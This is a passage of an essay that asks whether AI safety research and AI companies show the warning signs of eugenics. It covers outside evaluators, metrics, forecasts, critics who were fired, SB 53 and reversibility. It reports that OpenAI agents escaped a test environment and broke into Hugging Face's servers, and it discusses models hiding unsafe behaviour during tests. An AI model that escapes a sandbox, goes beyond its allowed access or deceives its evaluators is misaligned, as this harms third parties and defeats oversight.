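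Outside evaluators are the main exception. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August. Redwood Research, another non-profit, also investigated. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. METR has hired people from AI companies and from the field's funders. Both groups are independent of OpenAI, as Laughlin never was of Davenport, but neither is independent of the AI safety community.

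### Do numbers replace the aim?

Every case in the earlier comparison relied on an unchecked measure, and so does AI safety. Silva and Oduro found that 94 per cent of the safety papers in their sample relied on automated metrics. Only 11 per cent of these safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Their definition of ethics research centres on harm to people and groups, which would by itself produce some of that gap.

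An automated score is useful if it tracks what people care about. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Several interviewees doubted that common tests measure harm at all. One complained that people "have this obsession with a single metric" and put harm on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100. The interviewees volunteered, and many already favoured research with human subjects, so their views may not be typical.

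Bo and colleagues also describe research on explainable AI, a neighbouring field. Researchers there built tools that give reasons for a system's output, assuming that explanations would help people make better decisions. They measured how well a tool explained a model, although this didn't show whether decisions improved. Others discovered the mismatch by testing the assumption with real users, and found that explanations could make people trust the system too much and make worse decisions.

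Lawmakers need simple measures too. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI systems, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so. This threshold is easy to define in a law, but it would miss a developer that trained a dangerous model with fewer operations. Legislators would have to keep checking whether it still identifies the models that worry them.

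People in the field often exchange estimated probabilities of catastrophe. Such a number can help someone decide what to work on, but it becomes a problem if a grantmaker or a minister treats it as a measurement, because nobody can count how often civilisations survive advanced AI. Chen's list of questions for grantmakers shows how easily such numbers spread. One question is how likely leading AI companies are to lose most of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low" and added that Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in question, had put it at 10 per cent.

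This is a bad habit, but it is much less serious than what happened at Vineland. Nobody confines a person because of an estimated probability of catastrophe. The commenter also added "I would have guessed higher", so they had not let the number replace their own judgement.

### Forecasts that can fail

Eugenicists made predictions about heredity that would take generations to test, whereas some AI forecasters make predictions that can be tested within a year or two.

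The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research and overtakes the best human researchers in 2027. The group has since publicly revised its timelines.

Revising a forecast in public is good practice, and Davenport never did so with his prediction that one generation of segregation would nearly empty the asylums. But a missed forecast may be only weak evidence against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 5 per cent. If it happens, the result favours the forecaster by 0.50/0.05, or 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by only 0.95/0.50, or about 2 to 1. If the event didn't happen in 2027, that would therefore count against a forecaster who had given it even odds for that year, but not decisively. Several such misses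 would be much stronger evidence.

### What happens to critics?

People in AI safety often criticise one another in public. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the popular effort to reverse-engineer the insides of AI models "misguided" and blamed its popularity partly on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Google DeepMind later cut back some of its work in that area, according to Transformer, though it may have had other reasons. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" in AI models with 1970s research that claimed to teach apes language, in which scientists wanted the result so badly that they read too much into what the apes did. The group warned that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

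Like Heron, the critics who gave this warning took the danger seriously and wanted better evidence for it. But the two sides have no long feud this time, so other researchers can agree with the critics without joining a rival school.

Criticism from people further from the field gets less engagement. When somebody posted the study by Ahmed and colleagues on LessWrong, it drew three comments. One reader found the abstract hard to follow, the poster replied that the paper was someone else's, and the last comment was about formatting. Nobody discussed the findings. A single thread proves little, but letting people post criticism isn't enough to pass Longino's test, which is whether beliefs change in response to it.

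OpenAI's dismissal of three of its safety researchers in autumn 2026 is harder to judge. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter saying they feared the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

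Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds the reasons each of them says they were given. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR had been his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, without giving details. It did not connect the dismissals with METR.

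Both accounts could be partly true. Employees can break a rule about confidential material, and a company can enforce the rule more eagerly against people who cause it trouble. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge, because OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the investigation and kept the findings private. The case reflects worse on the company than on AI safety research, since those who lost their jobs were safety researchers. They also worried that OpenAI would use the affair as a reason to give outside auditors less access, which would weaken the most useful check described here.

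The law would probably not have helped them much. SB 53 protects employees who report a breach of the law, and it lets those responsible for safety report a "catastrophic risk" even when no law has been broken. The danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The report has to go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, not to an outside evaluator such as METR.

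LawAI also points out that the evaluators have no protection of their own and that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A dismissed employee can sue for damages, which may be the bigger deterrent. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections late in the bill's passage, although companies often hire contractors to test their models.

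Federal proposals to protect AI whistleblowers were still before Congress in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described why employees need them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal is retaliation, and that the remaining staff notice what happened.

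### Would any result change the recommendation?

One argument in AI safety resembles Goddard's. He recorded normal parents as carriers whenever they had a feebleminded child, so hardly anything could count against his theory. Navaie writes that because an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", meaning that the model is concealing its real goals. If a model is judged dangerous whether it passes or fails, the test can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

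The worry behind this is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A pass is evidence of danger only if dangerous models pass more often than safe ones. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, 90 per cent of dangerous models pass because they hide it, and 99 per cent of safe models pass. Then the chance that a model is dangerous, given that it passed, is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.2 per cent

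The pass lowered the estimate only from 10 per cent to 9.2, so the tester learned almost nothing from it. That is a good reason to want a better test, but it does not justify more alarm.

Researchers have better tests than Goddard had. They can check whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching, look at what happens inside it, and give it to a rival team to test. Agents also don't always hide what they do. In the July break-in, they misbehaved during an evaluation, and investigators could later reconstruct what had happened.

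It is too early to say whether AI safety advocates would make the same recommendation whatever the evidence showed. A supporter of a halt to AI development can argue that it is urgent if advanced AI is forecast to arrive soon, and that there is time to arrange it properly if the forecast is longer. Both arguments might be right. But someone who would support a halt under any forecast is not using the forecast to decide. Pearson and Moul reasoned in this way when they counted both high and low death rates against Jewish immigrants. Supporters of a halt could remove the doubt by saying now which results would lead them to drop the proposal.

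Companies that want to build very powerful AI have a longer record. Transformer describes how their leaders warn that such systems could be catastrophic, then argue that responsible people must build them before irresponsible ones do. Ahmed told Hendrix that they also appeal to politicians' fear that the United States will lose its dominance. So the companies treat the promise of great benefits, the danger and foreign competition all as reasons to build quickly.

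At least one company has changed its position on regulation, though not on whether to keep building AI. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company may have been responding to the evidence, to bad publicity or to both.

### Who can refuse, and what could be undone?

*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that American voters want AI regulation. This suggests that companies are working under looser rules than many of the people affected would choose, though someone who wants regulation may still oppose a particular law. It isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, just as the House's 323 to 71 vote to restrict immigration in 1924 wasn't evidence about immigrants' heredity.

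Those people have few ways to refuse. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Silva and Oduro note that companies write their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that would make them act, without consulting the public. People can vote for politicians who promise regulation, but voters in Kenya or Brazil have no say over California law.

The companies that would bear most of the direct cost of safety rules can defend themselves very well, with political funding that the patients at the Virginia Colony never had. According to Hashim and Irwin, Leading the Future, a political fund created to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI co-founder. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter with no new donations, while funds on the AI safety side had become a major force.

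A pause would also harm people without lobbyists. Workers might lose jobs, and patients might wait longer for a medicine that AI would have helped to find. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the movement for raising the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. A coalition that included such patients would have to take their objection to a pause seriously.

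Some policies can be undone more fully than others. A government can quickly repeal a reporting rule. It can also lift a pause, but that would not help a patient who died waiting. If a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. If people lost control of a system much more capable than themselves, they might never get a chance to correct the mistake.

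The rule for standards of proof given earlier, p > C / (B + C), can mislead people here. If a policy costs C and would prevent harm B worth 99 times as much, the theory behind it needs only a 1 per cent chance of being true. If the harm is human extinction, an advocate can make B as large as he likes, and a one-in-a-million chance will justify almost any cost. A company that promises to cure every disease can make B just as large. Eugenicists too set the interests of all future generations against those of the one person on the operating table. When the threshold falls this low, the decision depends on the size of B and hardly at all on the evidence. A sensible precaution is to limit what a policy may do to anyone, however large the promised benefit, and to let it expire unless the evidence improves.

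### How do the answers differ from those for eugenics?

| Sign | AI safety research | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judged evidence | Mostly yes | Mostly yes, with some outside evaluation |
| Unchecked measure | Yes | Yes |
| No voice | No, for rules on companies | Yes, for most people outside them |
| Permanent loss | No for reports and audits, partly for a long halt | Possibly, and on a very large scale |
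| Unanswered criticism | Mixed, and worse for outsiders' criticism | Mixed |
| Fixed recommendation | Too early to tell | Yes on building, no on regulation |

The two warning signs that together best identified eugenics and lobotomy were permanent loss and advocates who judge their own evidence. AI safety research shows the second, and AI companies may well show both. However, the belief that AI could cause permanent loss comes largely from AI safety researchers, whose evidence has had too little outside checking, so the verdict on the companies partly relies on the field being tested. Company leaders have described much the same danger, but some of them learned about it from those researchers.

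AI safety differs most from eugenics in what its policies do. Virginia's law let a surgeon sterilize Carrie Buck. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements, with a penalty of up to $1 million. In November 2026 the state announced further steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the theory behind these rules is wrong, the main harm will be unnecessary paperwork for some rich companies. A worldwide ban would need much stronger evidence, because governments would have to enforce it against people as well as firms.

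AI safety researchers also don't need to sort people into better and worse kinds to make their case, except for the small group who want to breed or engineer more intelligent people to deal with AI. Many of the field's claims are about existing systems, so anyone with access can repeatedly test whether a model deceives its users or breaks into a server. Claims about systems that nobody has built are less secure, and tests on today's models don't establish them.

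### What could the field do now?

The Carnegie Institution could have sent sceptics to review the Eugenics Record Office's files in 1917, before taking it over, but it waited until the 1930s. AI safety funders could commission that kind of review while the field is still young. The reviewers should include people who have never worked in AI safety, and they should choose for themselves which results to check. Somebody other than the field's main donors or the AI companies should pay them, perhaps a public research agency or a fund financed by a levy that companies can't withdraw.

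California has made a start on the companies' side. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws signed in September. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other requires a public registry of auditors. OpenAI supported both, while a software trade association warned that they would fragment standards. The registry doesn't have to exist until 1 January 2029, which is more than a year too late for the systems that most need an audit if the *AI 2027* scenario is even roughly right.

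Legislators could also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and outside evaluators, and let employees take safety concerns to an accredited auditor. Without waiting for a law, researchers could give the same test to a comparison group, as Pearson recommended in 1909 and then failed to do himself, and report when a benchmark stops tracking harm. Anyone who recommends halting AI development, or racing ahead with it, could state publicly in advance what evidence would change their mind.
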